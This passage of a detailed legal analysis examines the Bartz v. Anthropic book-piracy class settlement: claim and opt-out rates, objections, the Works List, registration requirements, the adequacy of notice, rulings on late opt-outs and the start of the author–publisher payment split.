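Bishop had urged the judge to find out what percentage of authors had filed claims. She suggested, without data, that a 60 percent claim rate might consist of 55 percent claimed by publishers and only 5 percent by authors. Martínez-Olguín gave no figure for authors in her ruling.

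In March, with eleven days left to file claims, the settlement administrator had sent notices to 506,194 potential class members without getting them back as undeliverable. That was about five people for every claim, which suggests that the share of people who had filed was well below the 54 percent reported for works. The ratio is not a true participation rate, because more claims could still arrive and one claim could name several owners, who can receive their share without filing.

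The difference between counting works and counting people also undermines some of the comparisons with other cases. Class Counsel compared their 54 percent, a share of works, with a settlement that a court had approved after 9.26 percent of 9,374 class members claimed. Writer Beware noted that participation in class settlements averages less than 10 percent by some estimates. The *Bartz* response may therefore still have been unusually good, but a count of works can't show how good.

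Opting out was a clearer way to reject the money, and few did it. The 350 valid requests covered about five works each, or 0.37 percent of the works list in total. In *Churchill Village*, the Ninth Circuit upheld a settlement after 500 of the 90,000 class members, about 0.56 percent, had opted out. But counting works instead of people can understate the share of authors who opted out, because an author who withdraws five books hardly changes the percentage when one publisher may have thousands on the list.

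Counting people would still give a very low opt-out rate, about 0.07 percent of the potential members who received notice. Lack of publicity only partly explains this, since Class Counsel complained that outside parties had spent heavily on persuading members to leave. A more likely reason is that anyone who left gave up a fairly certain payment for a lawsuit they would have to bring themselves. Still, Writer Beware reported in July that about 100 authors and publishers who had opted out had filed a group of lawsuits.

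Statements from authors' organisations are better evidence of support among writers. Leaders of the Authors Guild, the Romance Writers of America and three other US groups told the judge that the settlement was "a genuine success". The Writers' Union of Canada reported "resounding support" among its members. These statements come from officials rather than surveys of authors, but they do not depend on how many titles a publisher owns.

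In NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, Charles Graeber, one of the lead plaintiffs, said he was proud that authors had got "a meaningful number" out of Anthropic, but he hesitated to call the outcome an all-out win.

### Requests for a trial and for other remedies

An objector named Ruden wanted Judge Martínez-Olguín to make the parties go to trial. She answered that she could approve a settlement for the rest of the class even if some members were willing to risk a trial. Her answer is fair to the rest, because a class trial would have forced that risk on everyone. Ruden's alternative was to opt out and sue over individual books, without the bargaining power of nearly half a million works.

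Other objectors wanted changes in how Anthropic does business. Burke-Garcia and Story proposed systems for licensing books, and Jacobson asked for a licensing arrangement. Stewart wanted Claude to credit its sources. Hale wanted the court to order that the "fraudulently-gained" AI be deleted, and DesJardins wanted Anthropic to stop training on scanned books. James Sills asked that every book the models use be destroyed.

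The US District Court for the Northern District of California overruled all of these objections. Judge Martínez-Olguín wrote that the requests went "beyond the scope of this Settlement and the remedies attainable thereunder". She pointed out that Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and that authors keep their claims over future conduct and the output of AI models.

Although the judge could not add terms herself, she could have refused approval because they were missing. The stronger defence of the settlement is that the authors were unlikely to win most of these terms at trial. DesJardins asked for an end to a practice that Alsup had already held to be fair use, and Hale's request conflicted with his ruling on training. Stewart's request concerned Claude's output, which the lawsuit did not cover. These points, several of which Class Counsel made in their motion, explain more than the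 judge's brief reference to scope.

The judge listed Hootman's letter among the complaints about the size of the payment and did not discuss her question about whether one payment was enough given Anthropic's continuing profits. An answer again follows from Alsup's ruling on training. If the training was lawful, the authors had no claim to a share of what Anthropic earned from it, and the settlement paid them for the downloads.

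Robert Sappington feared that the settlement would also prevent authors from suing over the continued use of models already trained on their books. Class Counsel called this incorrect because the release does not cover conduct after 25 August 2025. But the right to sue over later use may be worth little, because an author would have to show that running an existing model infringes copyright, a question neither judge had decided in *Bartz*.

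### Anthropic's statement about its training data

Class Counsel and the judge relied on Anthropic's statement that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi collections was in the training data of its commercially released models. Courthouse News reversed the meaning in its report of the hearing, writing that Anthropic must certify that it had used the collections for those models.

Liz Hyder disputed the statement, saying that one of Anthropic's models "outputs entire books". Class Counsel replied that she had not identified any pirated book that the model reproduced, and that Anthropic could lawfully have trained on books it had bought and scanned. Even if a model reproduces a book, its output does not show which copy the developers used to train it.

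The same reasoning limits what an author can learn from the statement, which concerns the source of the files, not the titles. It would be true even if Anthropic had pirated a listed book, later bought and scanned a printed copy, and trained Claude on the scan.

Martínez-Olguín quoted the statement as Anthropic's own and did not separately find that it was accurate. Class Counsel had some means of checking it, because the two sides had agreed on rules for inspecting training data and source code during the lawsuit. In their motion, they called the statement a certification but cited only the settlement agreement.

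If the statement is accurate, Anthropic did not train the models it sells on the pirated files, which removes one argument for deleting those models.

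## Which books were covered and how they were counted

Anthropic downloaded about seven million files from LibGen and PiLiMi, but the settlement pays for only 482,460 works. Duplicate files account for much of the difference, and most of the rest were books not registered with the US Copyright Office in time. In her final order, Judge Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California named 29 objectors who challenged the Works List or the rules behind it, more than objected to the size of the payment. Most of them wanted her to add books. Others, such as Victoria Pinder, had books on the list and objected to how the lawyers had counted them.

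### From seven million files to 482,460 works

According to rough figures in the class notice, which Bishop quoted in her April filing, Anthropic had downloaded about 4 million unique works. About 2.5 million were in languages other than English, which leaves about 1.5 million in English. The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live* lists the same number of English works, along with about three million duplicate files. Most of the non-English works were excluded because they had no US registration, and many of the English ones were excluded because their owners had registered them too late or not at all.

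In his fair-use order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Alsup counted five copies of lead plaintiff Andrea Bartz's *The Herd* in LibGen and PiLiMi, an example of the duplication. He counted only one copy of *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*, by lead plaintiff Kirk Wallace Johnson, from Books3, which the class does not cover. According to the *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC Notice*, authors keep their claims over Books3 copies of books that are not on the Works List.

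Comparing works with files makes the settlement's coverage look smaller than it was. Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* compared the 447,576 claimed works with seven million pirated works, which is a count of files, and arrived at about 7 percent. Of the 4 million unique works, about 11 percent were claimed and about 12 percent were on the settlement's list. Even by this measure, the settlement pays nothing for nearly nine in ten of the books Anthropic took.

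The authors' lawyers built the list from the files. According to Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup*, they found most ISBNs and ASINs in the text of the books, in the pirate libraries' catalogues or on copyright registrations. They took registered titles and owners from Copyright Office records and added publishers' and authors' names from commercial databases, with some checking by hand.

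Anthropic could then have added about 17,500 books and obtained releases for them at no extra cost, because the price stayed at $1.5 billion until the list passed 500,000 works. In their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement*, Class Counsel argued that its failure to do so "strongly suggests" the list was robust. This is fair evidence that Anthropic knew of few eligible books that were missing, but the company had little time to look. The two sides signed the term sheet on 25 August 2025 and had a final corrected list by 23 September, as Cader (2025) reported in *More Anthropic Settlement Documents and Answers Take Shape*.

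Some authors expected their books to be on the list because they had found them in a LibGen search tool published by *The Atlantic*. Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ* explains that the magazine compiled its data in March 2025, whereas Anthropic downloaded its copies in 2021 and 2022. LibGen had grown in the meantime. SFWA's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Anthropic/AI Settlement*, written for science fiction and fantasy authors, adds that some of Anthropic's attempted downloads failed. An author whose book is missing for either reason may never have had a claim against Anthropic.

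### Why a book needed an identifier and a registration

The ISBN or ASIN requirement was practical, because many books share titles and many authors share names, while an ISBN normally belongs to one edition of one book. Mondaq's *Judge Certifies Authors' Copyright Class Action Against Anthropic* notes that Anthropic's catalogues contained these numbers, so the lawyers could use them to trace each file to a registration. Class Counsel wrote in their *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* that matching books by author or title alone would be difficult, costly and prone to error.

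George Tombs and an objector named Leahy complained that the rule shut out journal articles, and Writer Beware called it "essentially unfair". The rule may also exclude books that went out of print before publishers began using ISBNs around 1970. Martínez-Olguín responded by quoting Alsup's observation that every registration certificate the lead plaintiffs produced had a matching ISBN. That is weak evidence about older books, because the lead plaintiffs are living authors with recent titles. The better justification is that the lawyers needed a method they could apply to millions of files, even though it excluded a few books they could have matched by hand.

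Registration matters more because an early certificate is evidence of the copyright's validity and ownership. An owner who did not register in time also generally can't recover statutory damages or lawyers' fees.

Under a separate provision, the owner of an American work must register it before suing for infringement, but can register after the infringement has occurred. Most works first published abroad are exempt. The exemption depends mainly on where a book was first published, so an Italian author whose novel first appeared in New York still has to register before suing.

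### Foreign books

Eight Italian publishers, including Garzanti, Longanesi and Newton Compton, wrote to the court about the exclusion of their books. Bishop argued on behalf of foreign copyright owners that Congress had waived the registration requirement for foreign works, so Alsup had no power to impose one.

She wrote that at least 17 parties had raised this objection. Her number came from a footnote in Class Counsel's motion that listed everyone who opposed the registration rule for any reason. The list included Stacy Werner, whose complaint at the hearing was about independent authors and about publishers who neglect to register.

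Bishop is right that foreign owners can sue without registering, but that doesn't mean the class had to include them, because the exemption covers only the right to sue. The registration requirement for statutory damages has no general exemption for foreign works, and a federal court in New York applied it to them in *Football Association Premier League v. YouTube* (2009). Congress created the exemption for lawsuits in 1988, when the United States prepared to join the Berne Convention on copyright, not in the 1970s as Bishop wrote.

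An Italian publisher with an unregistered novel could therefore have sued Anthropic, but it would have had to prove its actual loss or Anthropic's profits from the infringement instead of seeking statutory damages. A court would have had to assess those amounts separately for each book. Alsup's class was manageable because every member could seek statutory damages and rely on a certificate as evidence. The Copyright Act doesn't require a court to put everyone who could sue individually into the same class.

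Class Counsel made these points about evidence and damages in reply. They also argued that the class did not exclude foreign or independent publishers, because "any author or publisher can register their work". This is a poor answer, since an owner who registered after learning of the lawsuit would have been too late for almost any book Anthropic had downloaded. Foreign owners also had less reason to register, because US law let them sue without registering.

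Martínez-Olguín didn't discuss the exemption for foreign works. She quoted Alsup on the purpose of registration and held that owners of omitted books keep their claims. That is enough to reject the argument that the exclusion was unlawful, because the exclusion took no legal rights from foreign owners.

Their complaint about fairness is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic copied their books in the same way as the listed ones. But adding 2.5 million works without increasing the fund would have reduced the payment per work, before deductions, from $3,109 to about $500. If Anthropic had instead paid the agreed $3,000 for each work beyond 500,000, it would have owed more than $7 billion extra. It had no reason to pay that much to settle claims that could not yield statutory damages.

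### Publishers who failed to register

Werner's objection concerned authors who had relied on someone else to register their books. Publishing contracts often make registration the publisher's job, and an author may not discover for years that nobody did it.

An Authors Guild survey suggests that the problem is real but can't show how common it is. More than 500 authors responded, listing over 1,400 books. For 54 percent of the books, the author confirmed that the contract required the publisher to register. For 864 books, authors said whether the publisher had complied, and for 804 of them, about 93 percent, they said it had not. The Guild warned that authors with a grievance were more likely to respond, so the true failure rate is probably much lower.

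These authors have the most obvious grievance of the excluded owners, though chiefly against their publishers. If a contract required registration, the author may have a claim for breach, and the missed settlement payment is a fairly clear measure of the loss. Macmillan promised to pay authors whose books were left out because it had not registered them, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. Martínez-Olguín could not order other publishers to do the same because they were not defendants.

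### Pen names and missed titles

Matthew Chase asked the court to add books connected with a pseudonym he sometimes uses. At the May hearing, a class member complained that the list disadvantaged small publishers and self-published authors by excluding pseudonymous works, Courthouse News reported.

A book published under a pen name qualifies for the class if it meets the same conditions as any other book. Class Counsel replied to Chase that his books were not part of the lawsuit and that he had no standing to object, but did not explain why the books were missing. A pen name may make a listed book harder to find because the search tool shows the author named in the registration separately from the author named in commercial databases, and the two can differ.

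Claiming could also publicly connect authors' real names with books they published under pen names to protect their privacy. Alsup (2025), in *Further Order*, ruled that the public could know who received each award. He suggested publishing a table of awards listing each recipient's legal name and the registration concerned.

Natasha Grace wanted a way to submit titles missing from the list. Some of her books were under a group registration (a single registration covering several works) and were not on it. Her request was sensible because authors had little chance to check the list before it became final. Class Counsel announced the public search tool only after preliminary approval on 25 September 2025, when the final count was already before the court.

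Adding a few thousand books would have cost other class members little. Even filling the list to 500,000 would have lowered the gross payment per book only from $3,109 to $3,000. Time was a greater obstacle, because each added book could have brought an author and a publisher into the class, and both would have needed notice and a chance to opt out.

Martínez-Olguín relied on the certainty of a fixed list, as Alsup had in his October 2025 opinion for the US District Court for the Northern District of California. If a book left off the list was registered in time, its owner can still seek the full range of statutory damages. That helps an owner who is willing to sue, but not an author who wanted $3,000 without a lawsuit.

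### What a surviving claim is worth

An owner who never registered, or registered too late, is left with a much weaker claim. The owner can recover their actual loss and any additional profits the infringer made from the infringement. The loss from one unauthorised download may be no more than the price of a book. A lost licence fee could be larger, but the owner would have to prove what a licence was worth.

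Alsup's view of training makes both routes difficult. If Anthropic could lawfully train on a purchased copy, an author can't easily claim a fee for permission to train. It is also hard to attribute the company's revenue to the illegal download when a lawful copy would have served the same purpose. Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, more than almost any book, and an owner who missed the registration deadline can't recover lawyers' fees. The claims would be worth more if a higher court decided that training required a licence.

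Copyright owners could bring a cheaper claim before the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal within the Copyright Office. The board can award up to $7,500 for a work registered too late for ordinary statutory damages, and up to $15,000 in total for such works in one case. The owner must apply for registration before filing. Anthropic could stop the case by opting out, and a company facing thousands of similar claims would have good reason to do so.

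Excluded owners also have only three years to sue under US law, and the Ninth Circuit generally counts from when an owner discovered the infringement or should have discovered it. Class Counsel said Anthropic revealed its use of LibGen and PiLiMi only shortly before the main court rulings of 2025. An owner who could not have known earlier might therefore have until 2028, but Martínez-Olguín did not rule on deadlines when she held that omitted claims survive.

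Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* observed that people outside the settlement were already suing, and cited cases brought by Chicken Soup for the Soul and the journalist John Carreyrou. Writer Beware reported that authors and publishers who opted out are seeking statutory damages of up to $150,000 a work. Owners without a timely registration, such as the owner of an unregistered Italian novel, cannot seek those damages, so these cases are a poor guide to their prospects.

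### Several books under one registration

Pinder's objection was different because the settlement did cover her registration. The fund makes one payment of about $3,109, before deductions, for each copyright registration number on the list. An author who registered four books separately would receive about $12,400 before deductions, while an author who registered the same four books together would receive a single payment.

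In her first objection, which Authors Alliance quoted, Pinder complained that the settlement had "collapsed" more than 40 of her books into one work. She gave the same figure in her reply, and the hearing report also puts the number at 40 novels. One payment for each of 40 books would have come to about $124,000 before deductions.

Class Counsel counted registrations because some entries on the list had an ISBN for one book and a registration number for another. They needed one identifier to settle such conflicts, and only the registration number appeared exactly once for each of the 482,460 works. Counting ISBNs would have been unfair in a different way, because the hardback, paperback and ebook of the same novel usually have separate ISBNs.

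This explains why the registration number was a good general rule, but not why group registrations couldn't be an exception. The lawyers could have counted the distinct titles under each group registration. According to Authors Alliance, Pinder said Class Counsel had told her that separate payments might be a "windfall". But she says each novel was published independently, had its own ISBN or ASIN, and was used by Anthropic. If that is right, 40 payments would have treated her like any other author with 40 books.

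The law on damages also gives her some support. Statutory damages require registration, but the number of registrations does not determine how many awards an owner can receive. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2023), the Ninth Circuit allowed separate awards for photographs that their owner had registered together, because each had independent economic value. Novels sold individually seem to meet that test.

The best legal argument against Pinder is that the Copyright Act counts "all the parts of a compilation" as one work for statutory damages. If she had published her novels as a single collection, a court might have allowed only one award. What her registration certificate covers would also matter, because the Copyright Office has no general option for registering separately published novels as a group.

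Nobody appears to have relied on the compilation rule. Class Counsel did not cite it when they defended the registration number in their March motion, and Authors Alliance found that counsel's April draft did not address group registration on the merits. Martínez-Olguín did not mention it either when she overruled the objections. She therefore never had to decide whether independently published novels form a compilation just because they share a registration.

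The ruling that unlisted works are unaffected suits Grace, who wanted to add missing books, but it doesn't make clear which books Pinder has released claims for.

If the listed work is a single novel, she has been paid for one book and can still sue over the rest. But Class Counsel had told the court that the registration number defines the work whenever the details of an entry conflict. On that reading, all the novels under her number are on the list, and she has given up her claims over more than 40 books for one payment. The judge did not choose between these readings. Alsup had required the list to prevent this kind of dispute about what the settlement released.

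An objector named Houghton argued that the list was unclear because it had more than one "Unique ID", a number the settlement administrator had assigned for filing claims. Judge Martínez-Olguín replied that these numbers were only administrative and that the registration number identified each work. The administrator had received two timely claims from Houghton, each with a different ID. The judge did not say whether they concerned the same book, but a second ID could not lead to a second payment for one registration.

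## Whether notice was adequate and who could leave late

An owner of a listed book who did nothing by 9 February 2026 generally lost the right to sue Anthropic over the released claims, even if they had never heard of the settlement. A court can bind people who stay silent only if someone first made a serious attempt to notify them. Rule 23 requires "the best notice that is practicable under the circumstances", including individual notice to everyone whom the lawyers can identify through reasonable effort. In his October 2025 opinion for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Alsup also applied a Supreme Court test that required the lawyers to do what someone who really wanted to inform the absent owners might do.

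The test concerns effort, so notice can be adequate even if some owners never get it. Alsup cited the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Silber v. Mabon* (1994) for this rule.

### How many owners the notices reached

The settlement administrator, JND Legal Administration, collected addresses from the Copyright Office, the ISBN agency Bowker, Amazon, writers' organisations and more than 170 publishers. It sent notices to 594,945 potential class members. Notices to 506,194 of them were not returned as undeliverable, and these recipients were linked to 480,114 works, or 99.5 percent of the list. The envelopes carried a court endorsement so that they would not look like junk mail. They contained a question-and-answer booklet (the long-form notice) and a bookmark-sized summary (the buckslip).

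The administrator relied on advertising to reach owners without a known address. It placed notices in *Publishers Weekly*, *The Atlantic* and Canadian newspapers, and bought about 100 million online advertisements. Alsup expected 95 percent of the class to see at least one of those. By 19 March the settlement website had received 1,077,135 visitors.

Pierce Story objected that the administrator had located only 66 percent of the authors on the Works List. Class Counsel answered in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* with a figure of 99.5 percent, which Judge Martínez-Olguín also relied on. That figure is the share of works for which notice reached at least one owner, such as the publisher, so it and Story's figure could both be right.

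In her final order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Martínez-Olguín held that the result was within the 70 to 95 percent range that the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, considers reasonable. A rate of 99.5 percent would be above that range. The range refers to the share of class members reached. The nearest figure for people is about 85 percent, the share of those on the mailing list whose notices did not come back. That is within the range, but it excludes owners whom the administrator never identified.

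Class Counsel also told Story that the settlement had a second safeguard. When somebody claims for a work, the administrator notifies any other owners named on the claim form, who then have 70 days to file their own claims. Owners who don't respond still receive a check for their share.

This protects an author's share of the payment, but many claims arrived after the opt-out deadline. An author who first heard of the settlement through one of those claims could no longer opt out and sue.

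The effort still seems to meet the legal standard. The administrator searched the obvious registries, asked the publishers and advertised where writers were likely to look. Story's complaint casts more doubt on whether every author had a real choice than on whether the lawyers did enough.

Section 501(b) of the Copyright Act requires courts to have notice served on anyone whose interest a copyright case is likely to affect, and Lea Bishop argued that only the named plaintiffs had received it. Alsup had already decided that a summary of the complaint in the class notice satisfied the section, so the lawyers did not have to enclose the complaint with every letter. No appeals court had settled the point. Class Counsel relied on his ruling, and Martínez-Olguín did not discuss the section in her findings on notice.

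### A process steered towards claims

Two objectors, Hampton and Chakanga, both represented by James Bartolomei, complained that the notice pushed authors towards taking the money. They called it "a tool of suppression drafted in a non-neutral way". Alsup had made a similar criticism two months earlier.

Claims opened when the settlement website went live on 2 October 2025, weeks before most class members were due to receive a letter. On 16 November Alsup asked Class Counsel where they had clearly told him that people could claim before direct notice arrived. *Plaintiffs’ Response to Request for Information* (2025), filed the same day, cited a provision in the distribution plan he had approved. By then, class members had filed more than 18,000 claims, and 11 requests to opt out had come in. Class Counsel were "confident" that the claimants knew they could opt out, because several pages of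 the website described how.

Alsup then examined the website himself. In his *Third Order on Status Report re Class Notice* (20 November 2025), he concluded that "the entire process engineered by class counsel is steered toward submitting claims". The homepage had a prominent button for filing a claim but none for opting out. Class Counsel had promised an online opt-out form, but there wasn't one. The claim form did not mention the right to opt out, and a shared link could take someone straight to it. Alsup thought people had probably completed the form without realising they had another option.

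The draft email had similar faults. It invited recipients to use a number to file a claim before it greeted them. Alsup had refused to approve it two days earlier. In the same order, *Further Order on Status Report re Changes to Class Notice*, Alsup (2025) found that the long-form notice made it "hard to get out but easy to get back in". The settlement agreement required detailed information about the work and its ownership both from people who left and from people who wanted to return, but Class Counsel had listed those requirements only for those who left. In an earlier order, Alsup (2025) had reviewed changes to wording that falsely implied payment was guaranteed.

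Alsup ordered Class Counsel to disable the online claim form immediately and to remove nearly everything from the website except the approved notice and key court documents. They could restore the rest once claiming and opting out were "equal in dignity". Any button for one had to have a button for the other nearby, and if the claim form was pre-filled, the opt-out form had to be just as easy. Visitors had to see all four options and their consequences before reaching any button. Class Counsel had until 7:30 a.m. on 25 November to finish.

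But Alsup did not arrange to check the corrected notice before it went out. "The Court does not need to nor want to see the notice again," he wrote in *Order on Joint Motion to Extend the Notice Deadline* (2025), also dated 20 November. Class Counsel had six days left to send the direct notices and had asked for 22 in total. He extended the deadline by seven days, to 1 December.

According to Authors Alliance, Chakanga later argued that Alsup had commanded equal treatment in these orders but had never found that Class Counsel achieved it. Martínez-Olguín replied that the court had reviewed the notice in detail several times and given "precise directives". That doesn't quite answer Chakanga's argument, because the orders she cited came too early to show whether the lawyers complied, though they are good evidence of what Alsup wanted and of what had gone wrong before November.

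The official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, offers better support for her conclusion. After the orders, its options page described claiming and opting out side by side, with a form for each that members could send by email or post. The page also explained that if one owner opted out, the work would be removed for every owner. An author who read it would have had little trouble learning how to opt out.

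The adequacy of notice is harder to judge for the early claimants, who had made their choice on a website that Alsup considered misleading. Class Counsel promised that all of them would receive the direct notice and could still leave before the deadline, and Alsup ordered the booklet to open with a warning to earlier visitors that some answers had changed. That gave them a fair second chance, though someone who has already filed a claim has less reason to study a long booklet.

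By mid-November there had been about one opt-out request for every 1,600 class members who had filed claims. By 19 March there was one valid opt-out for roughly every 280 claims. Alsup's corrections may have contributed to the increase, but people who plan to opt out often wait until the deadline, and outside firms were encouraging class members to opt out.

Writer Beware reported that ClaimsHero, a law firm recruiting authors for separate lawsuits, had not made clear that signing up authorised the firm to opt them out of the settlement. Alsup insisted that class members sign opt-out requests and claims personally. He also urged anyone considering an outside firm to study the notice, the reasons for the settlement and the firm's record in court.

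### The missing fair-use ruling

Bartolomei's clients also said the notice concealed what authors could gain by leaving. EINPresswire's *Authors File Objections to Anthropic Book Settlement* (2026), a press release about the two objections, described the choice in the notice as a "false binary" between taking the payment and opting out and getting nothing.

Class Counsel answered this complaint well by pointing out that the notice gave the range of statutory damages, from $200 to $150,000 a work. The notice's warning that people who opted out would receive no payment was accurate, because it referred to payment "from the Settlement". Martínez-Olguín relied on the same range when she rejected the complaint.

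But an author cannot judge from such a wide range whether a claim is likely to succeed. The most useful document for judging that was Alsup's fair-use ruling, in which he explained why he would not excuse the pirated copies. According to Authors Alliance, Bartolomei argued at the May hearing that the ruling had never been on the settlement website and that the briefs behind it were also missing. He wanted class members to have another 35 days to decide.

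Martínez-Olguín did not dispute that the ruling was missing, but thought having it on the court's own website was enough. That is enough only if an author without a lawyer would know to look on a second website. Class Counsel could easily have posted the ruling, and neither they nor the judge gave a good reason for leaving it out.

The omission probably did little harm, because authors could read the main points in Alsup's October 2025 opinion on the settlement website. In a few paragraphs, he summarised the fair-use ruling and assessed the authors' chances at trial.

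### Records unsealed on 21 January

Thousands of pages of summary-judgment records, class-certification briefs and expert declarations stayed under seal until 21 January 2026. Class members originally had until 29 January to opt out, so the extension to 9 February gave them 19 days with the papers instead of eight. Chakanga argued that the sealing, together with a notice period that ran through the winter holidays, made the opt-out process defective. He cited *Avery v. TEKsystems*, which the Ninth Circuit had decided on 28 January.

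Class Counsel pointed out that neither Chakanga nor Hampton said they had been unable to read the newly opened papers before 9 February. Much of the briefing had also been public for longer. Martínez-Olguín added that the notice period exceeded the 35 days in the district's guidelines. She did not discuss *Avery*.

The period was nominally long enough. An owner sent a notice on 1 December had 70 days to decide, twice the guideline. Class Counsel counted only 56 days in their April draft, but that is still well above the guideline.

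Chakanga's stronger point is that the papers might have shown how good the evidence of wilful copying was, which an author would want to know before deciding whether to sue for up to $150,000 a work. Nineteen days is not long for someone without a lawyer to read thousands of pages. But Rule 23 requires only a description of the claims and the choices, not access to the evidence, and most people in class actions decide without seeing any.

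Extra time would have been easy to grant in January. By May, it would have reopened a decision that Anthropic had treated as closed for three months, and a large number of new opt-outs might have raised the question of the company's right to cancel. Bartolomei was right that an extension would not in itself have taken money from people who had claimed, but it would have made their payment less certain.

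### What counts as a good excuse

Members who asked to leave after the same deadline, 9 February, could do so only if they showed excusable neglect, the legal standard for accepting a late filing. Martínez-Olguín took the standard from the Ninth Circuit's decision in the Volkswagen "Clean Diesel" litigation (2018), under which a court "may" extend the time to opt out in such cases, so she had some discretion.

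Courts usually apply four factors from a Supreme Court bankruptcy case, *Pioneer Investment Services v. Brunswick Associates* (1993): the harm to the other side, the length of the delay and its effect on the case, the reason for the delay, and whether the person acted in good faith. The novelist Laura Esquivel relied on *Pioneer* in her papers. Martínez-Olguín did not go through the factors one by one, but her reasons mostly concern the cause and length of each delay.

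| Person | Knew of the settlement by | Asked to leave | Days late | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordi Castells | 12 February | 16 February | 7 | Allowed |
| Laura Esquivel | 10 February | 30 March | 49 | Allowed |
| Donald Passman | 17 April | 30 June | 141 | Refused |

### Esquivel and Castells

Esquivel, the Mexican novelist who wrote *Como agua para chocolate*, learned of the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline. She and Castells, her nephew and co-author, spoke to a lawyer two days later. Castells declared that he had never received the notice, and sent his request to the administrator within the week. Esquivel had a stroke and did not send hers until the end of March.

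Her copy of the notice arrived around 3 March, according to a filing quoted by Authors Alliance. She also told the court that she reads Spanish, could not understand the English text and had received no translation.

The point about language is weaker than the others. An early version of the long-form notice, the *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC Notice*, said in Spanish that a Spanish version was available by telephone or through the website. Martínez-Olguín recorded Esquivel's statement that there was no translation but did not decide whether it was correct. The document reached Esquivel three weeks after the deadline, so an offer of translation on it could not have helped her leave in time.

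Her illness explains most of the delay, and Castells's request was only a week late. Neither was known to have received a notice before the deadline and ignored it. Letting them leave the settlement late was a sensible use of the standard.

Class Counsel had proposed a different result in April. Their draft order would have denied both requests for the time being because Esquivel and Castells had not shown that the other owners of the six works agreed. Publishers, for instance, might own some of the rights and want the settlement money.

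Esquivel replied that nobody else had needed consent. Under the settlement, one owner who opted out on time removed the work for all its owners. Alsup had required people opting out to name any co-owners they could readily identify, and he thought that asking for more "would overburden the person's right to opt out". Class Counsel's proposed condition is hard to reconcile with that view.

One reason to treat late requests more cautiously was the risk to co-owners. When someone opted out on time, the administrator could notify the co-owners while that person could still rejoin. The deadline to rejoin had passed by the time Esquivel sent her request, so a publisher that had already filed a claim for one of her books could lose its share of the payment without having had any say.

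Martínez-Olguín allowed both requests without requiring consent or mentioning the argument. Her decision is consistent with the rules in the notice to class members, but she did not explain what a co-owner who had filed a claim in the meantime could do about it.

### Passman and the other refusals

Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, asked to leave the settlement on 30 June, nearly five months after the deadline. The administrator declared that she had mailed him the long-form notice and buckslip on 1 December, a reminder postcard on 9 March and a further notice on 29 April. All three mailings went to the address on his California State Bar profile, and none came back.

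Only the first of those mailings could have helped him opt out on time, because the other two went out after 9 February. Even a letter that was not returned may not have reached him, so the mailing record does not prove that he knew about the deadline in time to meet it.

Passman's conduct in the spring was more damaging. He asked his publisher about the settlement on 17 April, and a stamp on his copy of the April notice shows that it arrived on 13 May. He then waited 48 days to file. Esquivel, by contrast, had spoken to a lawyer within two days of hearing about the case. Passman was a lawyer himself, and Martínez-Olguín found no adequate excuse for his delay. She added that letting someone leave months after the deadline would undermine the finality of the settlement.

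She also refused seven other late requests in a single sentence, without naming the people who made them, because none of them had shown excusable neglect. Her count appears to place Esquivel among the five late requests received by 19 March, although Esquivel submitted hers on 30 March. There are seven refusals either way.

These refusals were stricter than Class Counsel's final position. In March, Class Counsel had told the judge that the distribution plan and schedule did not provide for late exits. In April they opposed Esquivel and Castells over consent, but at the May hearing they agreed, under questioning, to release even the people who had offered no excuse. Anthropic objected. Under the excusable-neglect standard, the judge could not simply accept Class Counsel's concession, because the people released could then sue Anthropic, which had not agreed to let them leave.

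### Why late exits mattered to Anthropic

The judge cited no written brief from Anthropic on late exits, but Anthropic said at the hearing that people who left could sue it, which gave it a clear financial interest in keeping them in the settlement. The company pays $1.5 billion however many people leave, so departures save it nothing. The first five late requests covered 45 works, worth about $140,000 in the settlement before deductions. If the owners left, that money would go to other claimants, and Anthropic could owe up to $6.75 million in separate lawsuits if juries awarded the maximum for wilful infringement.

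Some authors who had opted out were already asking for that maximum. In a notice about related lawsuits, Anthropic (2026) told the court that six of these authors, including the journalist John Carreyrou, had sued it and seven other technology companies in December 2025, and that another author had sued on 17 March. Anthropic had asked for the claims against it to be separated from the rest so that it could seek to connect them to *Bartz*.

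A larger case, *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, was filed on 17 June. According to Writer Beware, its 100 plaintiffs are authors, authors' estates and publishers, and each wants a separate jury trial. They are suing Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another founder, Benjamin Mann. They also seek damages of up to $25,000 for some violations of a second copyright statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

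A loose rule on late opt-outs could have brought in many more plaintiffs. ClaimsHero was still emailing authors between February and April, mostly after the deadline, and said that more than 1,000 authors and publishers had signed up. If any of them could opt out late without an excuse, they could stay in the settlement while they watched the other lawsuits, and leave only if the odds looked good. Anthropic would then have paid for a release without knowing who was bound by it.

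Ten late requests were not a threat of that kind, and granting all ten would have cost Anthropic little compared with $1.5 billion. The argument for refusing most of them is that granting them would give others an incentive to do the same. Some of the *Shakespeare* plaintiffs were asking to leave *Bartz* late. Any whose requests the judge refused remain bound by the release and cannot pursue the claims it covers.

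## How the money was divided between authors and publishers

Most authors who stayed in the settlement had to share the payment for each book with a publisher. Publishers with many titles stood to receive large sums. Writer Beware estimated Bloomsbury's half of the payments for its listed titles at about $21 million. Several objectors thought publishers would get too much, and Lea Bishop argued that they might have no right to any of the money.

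Judge Martínez-Olguín approved the plan for dividing the money in July 2026. By October, an association of textbook authors had told her that some publishers had claimed as much as 95 percent of the payment for a book.

### Why one book can have several owners

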